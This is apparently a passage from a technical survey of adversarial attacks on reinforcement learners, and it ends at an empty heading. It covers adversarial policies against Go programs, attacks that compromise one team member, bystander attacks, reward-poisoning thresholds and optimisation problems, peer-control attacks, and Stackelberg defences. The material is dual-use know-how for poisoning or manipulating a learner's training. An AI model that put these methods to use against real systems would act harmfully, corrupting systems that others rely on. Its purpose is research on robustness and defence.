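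KataGo has since adopted transformers too. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, announced that KataGo's new transformer networks give significantly stronger analysis and misread fewer complicated fights. Greater strength doesn't show that these networks resist new adversaries, and the vision transformer's losses are a reason to doubt that they do. That transformer was much weaker than KataGo, though, and Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a deeper one would fix the problem. The May 2024 network appears to be the latest version of KataGo with a published test against a newly trained adversary. On this evidence, the weakness has become harder to exploit, but nobody has shown that it is gone.

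### Would a policy near equilibrium be safe?

These experiments show that high average strength doesn't imply low exploitability. Suppose a win at Go counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players draw lots for colours, so that the minimax value is 0. A program that loses 97.3% of its games to some opponent earns about −0.95 per game on average, so its exploitability is at least about 0.95, close to the maximum of 1.

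Defenders of self-play can correctly reply that incomplete training is to blame. In a two-player zero-sum game, idealised versions of self-play converge to equilibrium. An exact equilibrium policy can't lose on average to anyone, and a policy with an exploitability of 0.02 would lose at most 51% of its games. The victims' losses therefore show that they were not at equilibrium, as Gleave and colleagues conclude about their robots. They add that self-play may have reached only a local equilibrium, in which neither player gains from a small change of policy but a very different policy can still win.

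Getting close to equilibrium is hard in a large game. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so no program can visit more than a tiny fraction of them. Self-play concentrates on positions that arise between two copies of the same strong player. If neither copy plays towards large rings, misjudging them has almost no effect on training results. An equilibrium policy has to cope with every legal move, including those only a weak player would make. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of the ring weakness because programs with different network designs share it.

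Nobody can check how close a Go program is to equilibrium, because calculating exploitability exactly requires a true best response, which is infeasible to compute in a game of this size. Weaknesses can also stay hidden for years. People had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, apparently without discovering the ring attack.

Other training methods may get closer. Wang and colleagues suggest counterfactual regret minimisation, PSRO and leagues of varied opponents. They point to a program that used a related equilibrium-seeking method to master Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a larger game tree than Go's. In a test in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies trained with methods such as PSRO and a league were mostly harder to exploit than one trained without a learning opponent, but a newly trained exploiter still learned to beat every one of them in more than half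 of its games. None of them was therefore an exact equilibrium, although a policy close to one could still lose slightly more than half of its games.

A more modest goal is to make successful attacks require too much computation to find. Tseng and colleagues use the computation needed to train a winning adversary as one measure of robustness. However, that computation may only be needed once. After one research group found the ring attack, people could learn it from game records and use it on programs whose networks they had never queried.

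### One compromised member of a team

The equilibrium guarantee for two-player zero-sum games doesn't carry over to cooperative teams, whose members have learned to rely on one another. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker that controls one team member and wants the whole team to fail. The other members' policies are frozen. The attacker can't choose which member to control and doesn't know the others' networks or rewards. It can see the full state while training in a simulator, but after deployment it sees only what its own member observes.

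Their method rewards the compromised member for influencing its teammates. A common measure of influence is mutual information, which is how much knowing one agent's action reduces uncertainty about another's. For the compromised member's action b and a teammate's next action a, it is

I(b; a) = H(a) − H(a | b)

where H measures uncertainty and both terms take the state and the other teammates' actions as given. An attacker can raise this number without changing anyone's behaviour, by choosing actions that match what the teammate was going to do anyway. This makes the second term small. Li and colleagues therefore drop that term and keep the first, which reflects how widely the teammate's behaviour varies as the attacker's action changes.

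Some changes in the teammates' behaviour are harmless, so a second agent learns by trial and error to pick, at every step, the target action for each teammate that would do the team the most long-term damage. The compromised member then earns reward for moving its teammates towards those targets. Li and colleagues report that the attack worked in StarCraft II and on simulated robots with several controllers, and that it was the first to succeed against a swarm of real robots.

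A team's failure is weaker evidence of a flaw than KataGo's defeats are. If four robots have to lift a table together and one doesn't lift, the other three fail however well they have learned. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) found this problem in a cooperative coin-collecting game. An ordinary adversary collected no coins and every victim scored zero, so the attack couldn't distinguish good victims from bad ones.

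To keep the adversary from just sabotaging the task, the paper requires it to stay rational, which means its policy must be the best way to play with some possible partner. Its successes then reveal more about the victim. In a cooking game, the adversary showed that the victim relied on both cooks moving clockwise around each other and failed with a partner that didn't.

### Bystanders

An attacker may be unable to join the victim's team or play against it. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses neutral agents, which share the victim's environment but take no part in its task. Examples are a third party's units on a StarCraft battlefield and other cars on a road.

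A bystander has no access to the victim's reward, so it can't train on the negative of that reward. Peng and colleagues instead reward the bystander for visible signs of the victim's failure, namely damage to the victim and delays to its task. These signs are hard to measure at each step when the bystander observes only part of the scene, so a separate network estimates a reward for each step from the bystander's observations. The network learns to make these estimates add up to the correct total for the episode.

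The table gives the victims' success rates in four StarCraft scenarios and two driving scenarios.

| Scenario | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One marine against one | 100% | 4% |
| One large walker against 30 small creatures | 100% | 10% |
| Eight marines against eight | 95% | 8% |
| Mixed squads of ten | 96% | 0% |
| Highway | 100% | 12% |
| Intersection | 72% | 28% |

The drops are large everywhere, though smallest at the intersection, where the victim already failed more than a quarter of the time. These figures don't show how much of the damage required a learned strategy, since extra cars can obstruct traffic whatever their policy. A comparison with random and motionless opponents, like those Gleave and colleagues used, would help. Peng and colleagues similarly object that the team attacked by Li and colleagues may have failed only because it lost a useful member. In their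 own experiments, making one member act at random also greatly increased failures.

Retraining had the same drawbacks as it did for the robots. On one StarCraft map, it raised the victims' success rate under attack from 0% to 80% but lowered their success rate without an attack from 95% to 35%. PATROL, a defence based on a Stackelberg game, kept the success rate at 82% in the one-marine scenario, but the rate fell to 38% when the attackers changed the number of bystanders and retrained them.

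## How does an outsider corrupt one learner's reward?

An outside attacker changes the learner's reward from r to r + δ during training, whereas an adversarial policy defeats its victim with moves the environment allows.

### What the attacker knows, changes and wants

A white-box attacker knows the environment and the learning algorithm, and may also read the learner's current Q-values. A black-box attacker sees only the states, actions and rewards as they occur.

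Researchers limit the attacker by the size of each change δ (at most Δ), by the total change over training, or by the number of steps on which δ isn't zero. The choice of limit matters because the attack that needs the smallest Δ can require a very large total change.

Some attackers only want to lower the learner's true return. Others want the learner to adopt a particular target policy. For example, a seller may want a shop's recommender system to favour that seller's products. The attacker may specify actions for only a few states and let the learner choose the rest.

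In an offline attack, the attacker edits a stored data set once, before the learner trains on it. In an online attack, the attacker must change each reward as it arrives, without knowing what the learner will do next. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, point out that the largest change to any one reward is a suitable measure of an offline attack's size, while the sum of the changes over time suits an online attack.

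### How far can false rewards move a Q-value?

If an attacker adds Δ to every reward, every Q-value rises by Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + …, which is Δ/(1 − γ). Zhang and colleagues prove that no online attack on a Q-learner can move a Q-value further than this from its correct value in the long run, however the attacker varies δ.

The proof compares the victim with two imaginary learners that visit the same states and take the same actions. One always receives r + Δ and the other always receives r − Δ. Both have fixed reward functions, so their Q-values converge under the usual conditions for Q-learning. The victim's Q-values always lie between theirs.

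The bound gives a threshold below which the learner is safe. An attacker can lower the best action's Q-value by at most Δ/(1 − γ) and raise another action's by the same amount. If the two changes together are smaller than the margin, the best action stays on top. The learner therefore ends up with the truly optimal policy whenever Δ is below

Δ₁ = (1 − γ) × (smallest margin in any state) / 2

A target policy's largest shortfall is the most by which the best action's Q-value exceeds the target action's in any state. If Δ is below (1 − γ)/2 times this shortfall, the attacker can't impose the whole target policy, though it may still stop the learner from reaching the optimal policy.

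Zhang and colleagues also give a threshold above which an attack is sure to succeed:

Δ₃ = (1 + γ) × (target's largest shortfall) / 2

The proof works backward from the Q-values the attacker wants. In each state where the attacker has a preference, it raises the target action's Q-value by Δ/(1 + γ) and lowers the others by the same amount, then derives the rewards that would produce these Q-values. A reward is the difference between an action's Q-value and γ times the value of the next state. Neither the Q-value nor the next state's value has moved by more than Δ/(1 + γ), so no reward has to change by more than Δ.

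For a given target, the threshold above which the attack is guaranteed to succeed is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times the threshold below which it must fail. That ratio is 19 when γ = 0.9 and 199 when γ = 0.99, so the theorems leave a wide range of Δ undecided.

### A worked example

In a simple example, the environment has one state and two actions. Action A gives a reward of 1, action B gives a reward of 0, both lead back to the same state, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The correct Q-values are 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 for A and 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 for B. The attacker wants the learner to choose B.

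The margin is 1, so the safety threshold is 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05. At this limit, the attacker could at most lower A's Q-value to 9.5 and raise B's to 9.5. The guaranteed-success threshold is 1.9 × 1/2 = 0.95.

A simple attack subtracts a fixed δ from A's reward and adds it to B's. Both actions lead to the same state, so their Q-values differ only by their immediate rewards, which are now 1 − δ and δ. B has the higher Q-value if δ is more than 0.5. The construction behind the 0.95 threshold is wasteful here because it splits the change unevenly. At that limit, it targets a Q-value of 9.5 for both actions, which requires a reward of 0.95 for each. This lowers A's reward by only 0.05 and raises B's by 0.95, when changing each by 0.5 would have closed the same gap.

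An attacker needs a Δ above 0.5 to keep B's Q-value above A's permanently, but a Δ between 0.05 and 0.5 can put it there temporarily. If Δ is 0.1, for example, the attacker first adds 0.1 to every reward until the Q-values are 11 for A and 10 for B, then starts subtracting 0.1 from A's reward. The learner chooses A most of the time, so A's Q-value falls quickly towards 9. It rarely tries B, so B's Q-value stays near 10 for a while and overtakes A's. But once the learner is choosing B regularly, it receives at most 0.1 a step, so B's Q-value drops and A's is soon higher again.

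### Attacks that ignore the learner's state and attacks that track it

A non-adaptive attacker chooses the reward change δ from the current state, the action and the next state, while an adaptive attacker also uses the learner's current Q-table. Both can succeed, but a non-adaptive attacker may have to wait a very long time for the learner to happen to reach the states that matter to the attack.

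Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with five states in a row and a goal at the right-hand end. Each move gives a reward of -0.1, and reaching the goal gives 1. The attacker wants the learner to move left into the wall at the left-hand end and to move right everywhere else. Under fixed false rewards, the learner learns to move right, so it reaches the left-hand end only through a run of random moves. If it acts at random 10% of the time, it moves left with probability 0.05, and each state added to the row multiplies the expected time to reach the left-hand end by about 19.

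The fast adaptive attack leads the learner to the target states one at a time, from the farthest from the start to the nearest. The attacker rewards moves towards the farthest state, teaches the wanted action there, and then turns to the next without disturbing what it has already taught. At each step, it reads the Q-table and picks a reward change δ just large enough to raise a wanted action's value above the others or lower an unwanted action's value below the wanted one's.

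Such changes can be large. In the one-state example, a single false reward for B adds αδ to its Q-value, where α is the step size. Raising that value from 9 to above 10 in one step requires δ > 2 if α = 0.5 and δ > 10 if α = 0.1.

On the five-state chain, the attack must fail below a threshold of 0.0069 and is guaranteed to succeed above a threshold of 0.132. The table shows the number of steps, out of 100,000, on which the learner's policy differed from the target.

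| Attack | Δ | Steps off target |
|---|---|---|
| Non-adaptive, built from the proof | 0.2 | 9,430 |
| Fast adaptive | 1 | 30 |
| Fast adaptive, improved by reinforcement learning | 1 | 13 |

The adaptive attacks had a much larger Δ, equal to the reward for reaching the goal, so the results aren't directly comparable. When Δ was 0.1, the best adaptive attacks were no faster than the best non-adaptive one. All of them still succeeded, although 0.1 is below the threshold that guarantees success. In another test, Zhang and colleagues gave every attacker a Δ of 2 and lengthened the chain from 3 states to 12. The number of steps off target grew roughly exponentially for the best non-adaptive attack they found and linearly for the adaptive ones.

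The polynomial-time guarantee for adaptive attacks also has three conditions. Δ must be large enough that it never restricts the attack, the learner must be able to travel between any two states reasonably quickly, as it can in a grid, and there must be few target states. The number of target states matters because the bound contains the factor (|A|/ε)ᵏ, where |A| is the number of actions, ε is the exploration rate and k is the number of target states. With two actions and 10% exploration, this factor is 20ᵏ. The time is therefore polynomial in the number of states only if k grows no faster than the logarithm of that number.

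An attacker can also use reinforcement learning to design the attack. The attacker treats the learner as its environment, with the learner's Q-table as part of the state and the reward change δ as the action. In four tests, an attacker that learned from scratch never imposed all the target actions, probably because it didn't discover the rarely visited target states. Starting from the fast adaptive attack worked much better. On one 10-by-10 grid, it cut the time needed from about 1,000 steps to about 500.

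### Poisoning a stored data set

Offline, the attacker can look for the cheapest attack before the learner begins. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, consider a learner that estimates the average reward and the transition probabilities from a data set and then computes the best policy for its estimates. The attacker replaces the recorded rewards r⁰ with new ones, r, by solving this problem:

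minimise ‖r − r⁰‖ subject to

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Q(s′, π†(s′)) for every s and a

Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every s and every a other than π†(s)

Here π† is the target policy, P is the learner's estimate of the transition probabilities, and R(s, a) is the average of the altered rewards recorded for action a in state s. The last line requires the target action's Q-value to exceed every other action's by at least ε. An ordinary Q-value equation contains a maximum over next actions, but this constraint guarantees that the target action has the highest Q-value, so the attacker can use that value in place of the maximum. This makes every constraint linear, and standard software can find the solution that changes the rewards least.

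A solution always exists, because the attacker can set the reward to (1 − γ)ε for every target action and −γε for every other action, which gives them Q-values of ε and 0 respectively. If the attacker measures an attack's size by its largest single change, the smallest successful attack is between (1 − γ)/2 and (1 + γ)/2 times the sum of the target's largest shortfall and ε. The same two factors appear in the thresholds for online Q-learning.

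In one of their examples, a learner can stay in either of two states for a reward of 1 or move to the other for 0. The data set contains each of the four combinations of state and action once, and the attacker wants the learner always to move. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the smallest successful attack swaps the rewards to 1 for moving and 0 for staying, changing each of the four by 1. Subtracting 1 from all four rewards would be an equally large change, but the learner would still prefer to stay.

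Other attacks needed only small changes. Ma and colleagues sent a simulated vehicle to a point one unit from its proper destination by altering 400 rewards. The changes had a Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squares) of 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards. In two grid mazes, the changes were about 12% and 3% of the original rewards by the same measure. However, the vehicle's controller had a restricted form, and the attacker could teach it only policies that are optimal for some quadratic cost.

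Rakhsha and colleagues solve a similar problem for learners that maximise their long-run average reward. They show that the attacker needs to compare the target policy only with policies that differ from it in a single state. With 100 states and two actions, that means 100 comparisons instead of about 10³⁰. Here too, reward poisoning is always possible if the attacker can choose any rewards. Changing only the transition probabilities may not be enough, because no such change can make one action better than another if every action gives the same reward.

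### The price of an online attack

The offline solution may not suit an online attack, because an online attacker's changes to rewards add up over time. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore leave the target actions' rewards alone and lower only those of the other actions. The attacker then has less to change as the learner settles on the target policy.

In the one-state example, suppose the attacker shifts both rewards by 0.55. It must make this change on every step, even after the learner has adopted B, so the changes total 550,000 over a million steps. It could instead leave B's reward at 0 and lower A's from 1 to −0.1. Each choice of A then adds 0.1 to the learner's regret under these false rewards. If that regret is 1,000, the square root of a million, the learner chooses A 10,000 times. The attacker changes the reward by 1.1 each time, or 11,000 in all. This attack needs twice the per-step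 change but 98% less change in total.

The attacker needs so much less corruption only because the learner stops exploring. A Q-learner that acts at random 10% of the time chooses A on 5% of steps forever, so the attacker has to keep corrupting its reward.

Rakhsha and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the environment. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) removes this assumption for tasks with a fixed number of steps per episode. The attacker estimates average rewards from what it observes but never learns the transition probabilities. It therefore sets each unwanted action's reward so low that the action would look worse than the target action even if it led to the best possible future and the target action led to the worst. Against any learner whose regret grows like √T over T episodes, the attacker's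 total manipulation of rewards is also on the order of √T, up to logarithmic factors.

### Attacks on deep reinforcement learning

These calculations need a finite list of states and actions, which a robot with continuous joint angles doesn't have. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attack neural-network learners without solving for the best attack. Their attacker knows which states and actions are possible but not how the environment or the learning algorithm works. The attacker can change only a limited number of rewards, each by a limited amount.

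The attacker aims to lower the true return of the best policy the learner finds at any point in training. This is hard, because the attack fails if the learner finds even one good policy along the way.

Adding a fixed amount to the reward at random moments is a weak attack. It changes a policy's apparent return in proportion to episode length, so if all episodes are equally long, the ranking of policies stays the same. Xu and colleagues designed two better attacks. One penalises the learner for doing what a good policy would do. The other generates a random policy and penalises every action that differs from it. If the penalty is large enough, the learner adopts the random policy, and the attacker then rarely has to intervene.

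They tested their attacks on standard control tasks and simulated robots, against widely used algorithms such as DQN, PPO and SAC. Corrupting a small fraction of the training steps substantially lowered the learned policy's performance in most cases. In *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Singh (2023) later used a black-box attack to make deep learners adopt policies chosen by the attacker, again with limited attack budgets.

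Knowing the learner's internal state also helps an attacker when the learner is a neural network. Zhang and colleagues trained a DQN agent to balance a pole on a cart for 200 steps, the maximum episode length, and then attacked it while it continued to train. A naive attacker subtracted 1.1 from each reward of 1, so the agent received −0.1 for every step with the pole upright. An attacker that had learned to respond to the network's weights ruined the policy much faster. However, the researchers froze all but the network's last layer to keep the attacker's problem manageable.

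### When poisoning fails or costs too much

Offline poisoning can always succeed if the attacker can set rewards to any number. But many real rewards have a fixed range, such as clicks (0 or 1) or star ratings. Rangi and colleagues show that an attacker who must keep rewards between 0 and 1, and can't change the target actions' rewards, sometimes cannot succeed.

One example has two states and episodes of two steps. Staying gives a reward of 0.25 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2, and moving to the other state gives 1. The attacker wants the learner always to stay, but can't lower any reward below 0. Even if moving gives 0, a learner that starts in state 1 gets 0.6 by moving and then staying in state 2, compared with 0.5 by staying in state 1 twice. If rewards had no lower limit, the attacker could set the reward for moving to −0.2, which would reduce the 0.6 to 0.4 and make staying the better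 choice.

The attacker could also break the other rule and lower the 0.6 by a little more than 0.1. If some episodes start in state 2, though, it would have to make this change in each of them, even after the learner had adopted the target policy. The total change would then grow in proportion to the number of episodes instead of its square root. The impossibility result therefore applies to attacks that keep the total change small, and an attacker willing to keep changing the reward can still succeed in this example.

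An attacker who can also change the learner's actions overcomes this obstacle. Whenever the learner chooses an unwanted action, the attacker secretly carries out the target action instead and reports a reward of 0. Rangi and colleagues prove that this attack works with rewards kept between 0 and 1, requires no knowledge of the environment, and needs total manipulation of order √T. No attack can succeed against every such learner with a lower order of manipulation.

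Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give a general test for whether an attack can succeed while changing the rewards by a total that grows more slowly than T. The test applies to linear MDPs, where a list of numbers (features) describes each state and action, and the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of the features. It involves finding false reward weights that leave the target actions' rewards unchanged, stay within a size limit, and make the target action best by the widest possible gap in every state the target policy visits. If the widest gap is positive, such an attack can impose the target policy on any learner with sublinear regret. If it is zero or negative, at least one standard learning algorithm resists every such attack. In the two-state example, the widest gap is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1.

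Features can protect a learner because they link the rewards of different actions. Suppose a learner chooses between a low, a medium and a high dose and assumes that the reward is a linear function of the dose. An attacker can teach it to prefer the low or the high dose, but never the medium one, because a straight line is never highest in the middle. The same assumption would also prevent the learner from discovering that the medium dose was best if it were.

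To test the theory, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues trained neural networks to find approximate linear features for three simulated control tasks. Different training runs produced different features, so the same task could be vulnerable or robust. For each task, they collected 100 vulnerable versions and 100 robust ones and attacked them for up to 20,000 episodes.

| Task | Rated vulnerable: attack imposed the target | Rated robust: attack failed to impose it |
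|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 91% |
| Mountain Car | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The test predicted most outcomes correctly, but the attack still succeeded against 7% to 12% of the versions the test rated robust. A failed attack is also weaker evidence than a successful one, because a different attack might have worked. The ratings apply to the learned features, not the tasks, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may offer no guarantee for the original environment.

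### How realistic is the assumed access?

The attackers in these papers need very different amounts of information.

| Attack | What the attacker knows | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | The whole data set and how the learner uses it | Any recorded reward |
| Zhang and colleagues | The environment, the algorithm and the current Q-table | Every reward, by up to Δ |
| Rakhsha and colleagues | The environment, but not the algorithm | Any reward or transition probability |
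| Rangi and colleagues | Each state, action and reward as it passes | Rewards for unwanted actions and, in one version, the actions too |
| Xu and colleagues | Which states and actions are possible, and the current step | A limited number of rewards, by a limited amount |

Even the online attackers who know least can watch every step and alter the reward before the learner uses it. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give the example of an untrusted simulator's supplier, who would have this access. The supplier could also falsify the observations or transitions, so protecting only the rewards would leave the learner exposed.

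Hostile users are a more familiar threat, but they have much less access. Zhang and colleagues point to Tay, a chatbot that Twitter users quickly taught to make misogynistic and racist remarks. The case shows that outsiders will try to corrupt a system that learns from them, but not that they can carry out the calculated attacks in these papers, since ordinary users can't read a Q-table or alter the feedback other people give.

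How much feedback such users would need to control depends on how far A's average reward exceeds B's in honest feedback. Suppose the one-state learner's rewards must lie between 0 and 1, and these users supply a random fraction f of them. If honest feedback averages 1 for A and 0 for B, they can lower A's average to 1 − f and raise B's to f, so they need more than half of the feedback to put B ahead. If honest feedback averages 0.50 for A and 0.45 for B, they need slightly less than 5%.

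## Where exactly do the two problems differ?

The table compares an opponent in a game with an outside attacker who falsifies one learner's rewards.

| | Opponent in a game | Outside attacker on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the adversary? | Another player | Someone who makes no moves and sits between the environment and the learner |
| What can it change? | Its own actions, which affect the transitions and the true rewards | The reward the learner receives |
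| Are the victim's rewards true? | Yes | No |
| When does it act? | During the victim's training or afterwards | Usually only during training |
| What limits it? | The rules of the game | A budget for changing rewards |
| What solution do researchers look for? | An equilibrium, or a best response to a frozen victim | The cheapest successful attack |
| What does the victim learn, if its learning works? | A good reply to the opponent it met | The best policy for the false rewards |

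By definition, the two problems differ in who the adversary is, what it can do and whether the rewards are true. The differences in timing, limit and solution are only what researchers usually assume, and all three have exceptions.

### Controlling the victim's peer

Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker who acts within the game but has a poisoner's aim. The attacker controls another agent, the victim's peer, while the victim is still training, and tries to make the victim adopt a target policy. The attacker fixes the peer's policy and the victim learns a best response to it, whereas in the attacks on Go programs and simulated robots, the adversary learned against a frozen victim. The attacker also tries to keep the peer close to its default behaviour, because a large departure might give the attacker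 away.

In their one-round example, the peer can play a or b, and the victim can play a, play b or do nothing. The victim earns 1 for matching the peer, 0 for a mismatch and r (between 0 and 1) for doing nothing. By default the peer always plays a, so the victim should play a too. The attacker wants doing nothing to be the victim's best action by a margin of at least ε.

If the peer plays a with probability q, the victim can expect q from playing a, 1 − q from playing b and r from doing nothing. The attack therefore works only if

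r ≥ max(q, 1 − q) + ε

The larger of q and 1 − q is never below 0.5, so the attack is impossible unless r is at least 0.5 + ε. If r = 0.3, for example, no q works. The peer also has to randomise, because the victim can earn 1 by matching a predictable peer. If r = 0.7 and ε = 0.1, any q between 0.4 and 0.6 works, and 0.6 is the closest to the peer's default.

A reward poisoner can leave the peer alone and raise the reward for doing nothing from r to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.1, the poisoner must add 0.4 if r is 0.7 and 0.8 if r is 0.3, but it succeeds in both cases.

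When r = 0.7, both attacks leave the victim doing nothing and truly earning 0.7. But only the poisoned victim is making a mistake. Its peer still plays action a every time, so matching it would earn 1. The victim with the randomising peer has learned correctly, since trying to match that peer would earn it at most 0.6.

The two attacks also scale differently. If all the rewards and ε double, the poisoner has to add twice as much, but the peer needs the same probabilities as before. In the game, the attack depends on how much of the peer's behaviour the attacker controls. With r = 0.7 and ε = 0.1, it needs to control at least 40% of the peer's moves, because the peer plays a on all the others.

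Mohammadi and colleagues argue that controlling a peer is often the more practical attack. The victim may compute its reward internally, where an attacker can't reach it. An attacker who controls a peer also doesn't need access to the victim's training, as long as the victim learns something close to a best response.

### Deciding whether an attack is possible

In the one-round example, a single inequality determines whether the peer can force the target. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that deciding this with many states is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can always do it unless P = NP.

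Their proof turns a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a game. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each containing three literals. A literal is a variable x or its negation, not-x. The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes at least one literal true in every clause.

The game starts by picking a clause at random, and the peer picks one of its three literals. The victim then moves, with these consequences:

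| Literal the peer picked | Victim follows the target policy | Victim deviates |
|---|---|---|
| x | Goes to the "value state" of x | Leaves with a payment worth 1 in the value state |
| not-x | Leaves with nothing | Goes to the same value state of x |

In the value state, the peer's action determines whether the victim gets slightly more than 1 or slightly less than 0. A victim facing x follows the target policy only if the expected reward in the value state is above 1, and a victim facing not-x does so only if it is below 0. It can't be both, so the peer can't pick x in one clause and not-x in another. The peer can force the target policy only if it can pick one literal from every clause without contradicting itself, which is possible exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

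The problem is hard because the peer's policy affects both the victim's rewards and how often the victim visits each state, and the conditions for a successful attack multiply the two together. If the peer can't affect the transitions, and the target policy visits every state whatever the peer does, the conditions become linear and standard software can solve the problem. Mohammadi and colleagues use this in a search method for the general case. At each step they hold the visit frequencies fixed, solve the easier problem for a small change in the peer's policy, and then recalculate the frequencies. In one test, the victim restocked a warehouse and the attacker controlled customer demand. The method found attacks that changed the peer's default policy less than those its simplified versions found, but it isn't guaranteed to find an attack whenever one exists.

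If a poisoner can set rewards to any number, an attack always exists. Limits on the rewards can make an attack impossible, as in the two-state example with rewards between 0 and 1. If the poisoner is editing a stored data set, checking whether an attack exists is still easy, because a limit on each reward only adds linear constraints to the poisoner's problem.

### False rewards at a mixed equilibrium

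A learner's safety from reward poisoning depends on its margin, the gap in Q-value between the best action and the next best. In a game, equilibrium play can reduce that margin to zero. In the two-by-two game from earlier, row 1 gives the row player 2 against column 1 and −1 against column 2, while row 2 gives −1 and 1. If the column player uses its optimal mix, playing column 1 with probability 2/5, each row gives an average reward of 0.2. With no margin between the rows, the row player can't safely tolerate any false reward.

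Suppose a poisoner adds 0.01 to the reward whenever the row player picks row 2. The rows now appear to be worth 0.2 and 0.21, so a learner that picks the action that looks best settles on row 2. If the column player keeps to its mix, the row player still truly earns 0.2 a round. But a column player who notices can switch to column 1, which lowers the row player's true return to −1, so a bonus of 0.01 can lead to a loss of 1.2 a round.

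The loss lasts only while the row player keeps choosing row 2. If it is still learning, it receives −0.99 for row 2 and eventually switches to row 1, but the loss is permanent if it has stopped learning.

Ties between actions are harmless in a one-agent task, because equally good actions give the same true return and nothing in the environment reacts to the agent's choice. Ties are unavoidable in a mixed equilibrium, because a player is willing to randomise between two actions only if they are equally good. Randomising protects the player from the other player.

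The poisoner is only partly to blame, however, because a learner that always settles on one row can guarantee only −1 even when nobody tampers with its rewards. The bonus just determines which row it picks. The same bonus doesn't change the strategy of minimax-Q, which solves a matrix game instead of picking the best-looking action. Its row player chooses probabilities that give it the same expected payoff against either column. A bonus for row 2 that doesn't depend on the column raises both expected payoffs by the same amount, so the probability of row 1 stays at 2/5 for any bonus below 3. To change that probability with a bonus this small, the poisoner has to make the bonus depend on the column. For example, adding 1 only when row 2 meets column 2 raises the probability of row 1 to 1/2 and lowers the true guarantee from 0.2 to 0.

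### An outside attack as a game

An outside attacker can also be modelled as a player. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, do this for an attacker who can interfere at four points in every step:

1. The environment enters a state s, which the attacker may replace with another state.
2. The victim is about to receive an observation o, which the attacker may falsify.
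3. The victim chooses an action a, and the attacker may substitute a different one.
4. The environment produces a reward r, and the attacker may change it before the victim receives it.

At each point, a fixed set of permitted changes limits the attacker, for instance to changes that are hard to detect.

If the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker faces an MDP. The state records what has happened so far in the current step, starting as s and growing to (s, o), (s, o, a) and finally (s, o, a, r). The attacker's action is the replacement it chooses, and the victim's policy and the environment determine the transition probabilities. The attacker receives a reward only at the fourth of these states, which could be the negative of the victim's reward, or 1 whenever the victim's action matches a target policy. Because the attacker acts four times in each step of the original task, its discount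 factor is γ^(1/4), which compounds to γ over a full step.

An outside attacker can therefore use ordinary reinforcement learning, as the opponent of a frozen Go program can. If there are finitely many states, observations, actions and possible rewards, the attacker's MDP is polynomially larger than the original one, so the attacker can compute an optimal attack in polynomial time. An attacker that doesn't know the environment or the victim's policy can learn the attack from a polynomial number of samples.

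A victim that is still learning fits the same construction in principle, because a learning algorithm is a rule for choosing actions from past experience. The attacker's state then has to include that experience or a summary of it, such as the Q-table in Zhang and colleagues' attack. But the polynomial bound is much less useful here, because it depends on the size of a table listing what the victim does after every possible history. If each step has four possible outcomes, there are about 10¹² possible histories after 20 steps.

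To defend itself, the victim chooses a policy knowing that the attacker will best-respond to it. This is a Stackelberg game with the victim as leader:

max over π of min over ν in BR(π) of V(π, ν)

π is the victim's policy, BR(π) is the set of the attacker's best attacks against π, and V is the victim's return. The minimum means that the victim assumes the worst when several attacks are equally good for the attacker. If the attacker wants only to minimise the victim's return, the game is zero-sum and the best defence is the victim's strategy in a Nash equilibrium. The usual solution for facing an opponent in a game then also applies to an outside attacker.

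How hard it is to find the defence depends mainly on whether the attacker can falsify observations. The results in the table assume that the victim sees the true state when there is no attack, and that rewards take finitely many values.

| Attacker | Finding the best defence |
|---|---|
| Can falsify observations | NP-hard, even approximately |
| Can't falsify observations, and wants to minimise the victim's return | Polynomial time |
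| Can't falsify observations, and has any aim, in a task with a fixed number of steps | Polynomial time |

False observations make the problem hard because the victim no longer knows which state it is in. Even if the attacker falsifies them in one fixed, known way, the victim faces a partially observable MDP (POMDP), a hard type of problem in which an agent has to act without seeing the full state.

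Without false observations, the two sides take turns in full view of the state, and the victim can work backwards from the last step. Suppose the attacker can only substitute actions and wants to minimise the victim's return. The value of state s at step h is then

V_h(s) = max over a of min over b of [R(s, b) + Σ P(s′ | s, b) V_{h+1}(s′)]

where b runs over the actions that the attacker may substitute for a. This resembles Shapley's operator, but the attacker sees a before choosing b, so the victim gains nothing by randomising.

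McMahan and colleagues illustrate the method on a 10-by-10 grid with patches of lava. The victim has 20 steps to cross between opposite corners. It earns 1 for each step it enters or stays at the goal and loses 20 for each step into lava. The attacker can interfere only in two unguarded regions near the other corners. Without an attack, the normal optimal policy earns 3. Its return falls to 0 if the attacker can move the victim, −100 if it can falsify the victim's position and −160 if it can substitute actions. The defended policy follows a route between the two regions and still earns 3. The example favours the defender because a safe route exists that is as short as the original one.

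### False rewards after training has stopped

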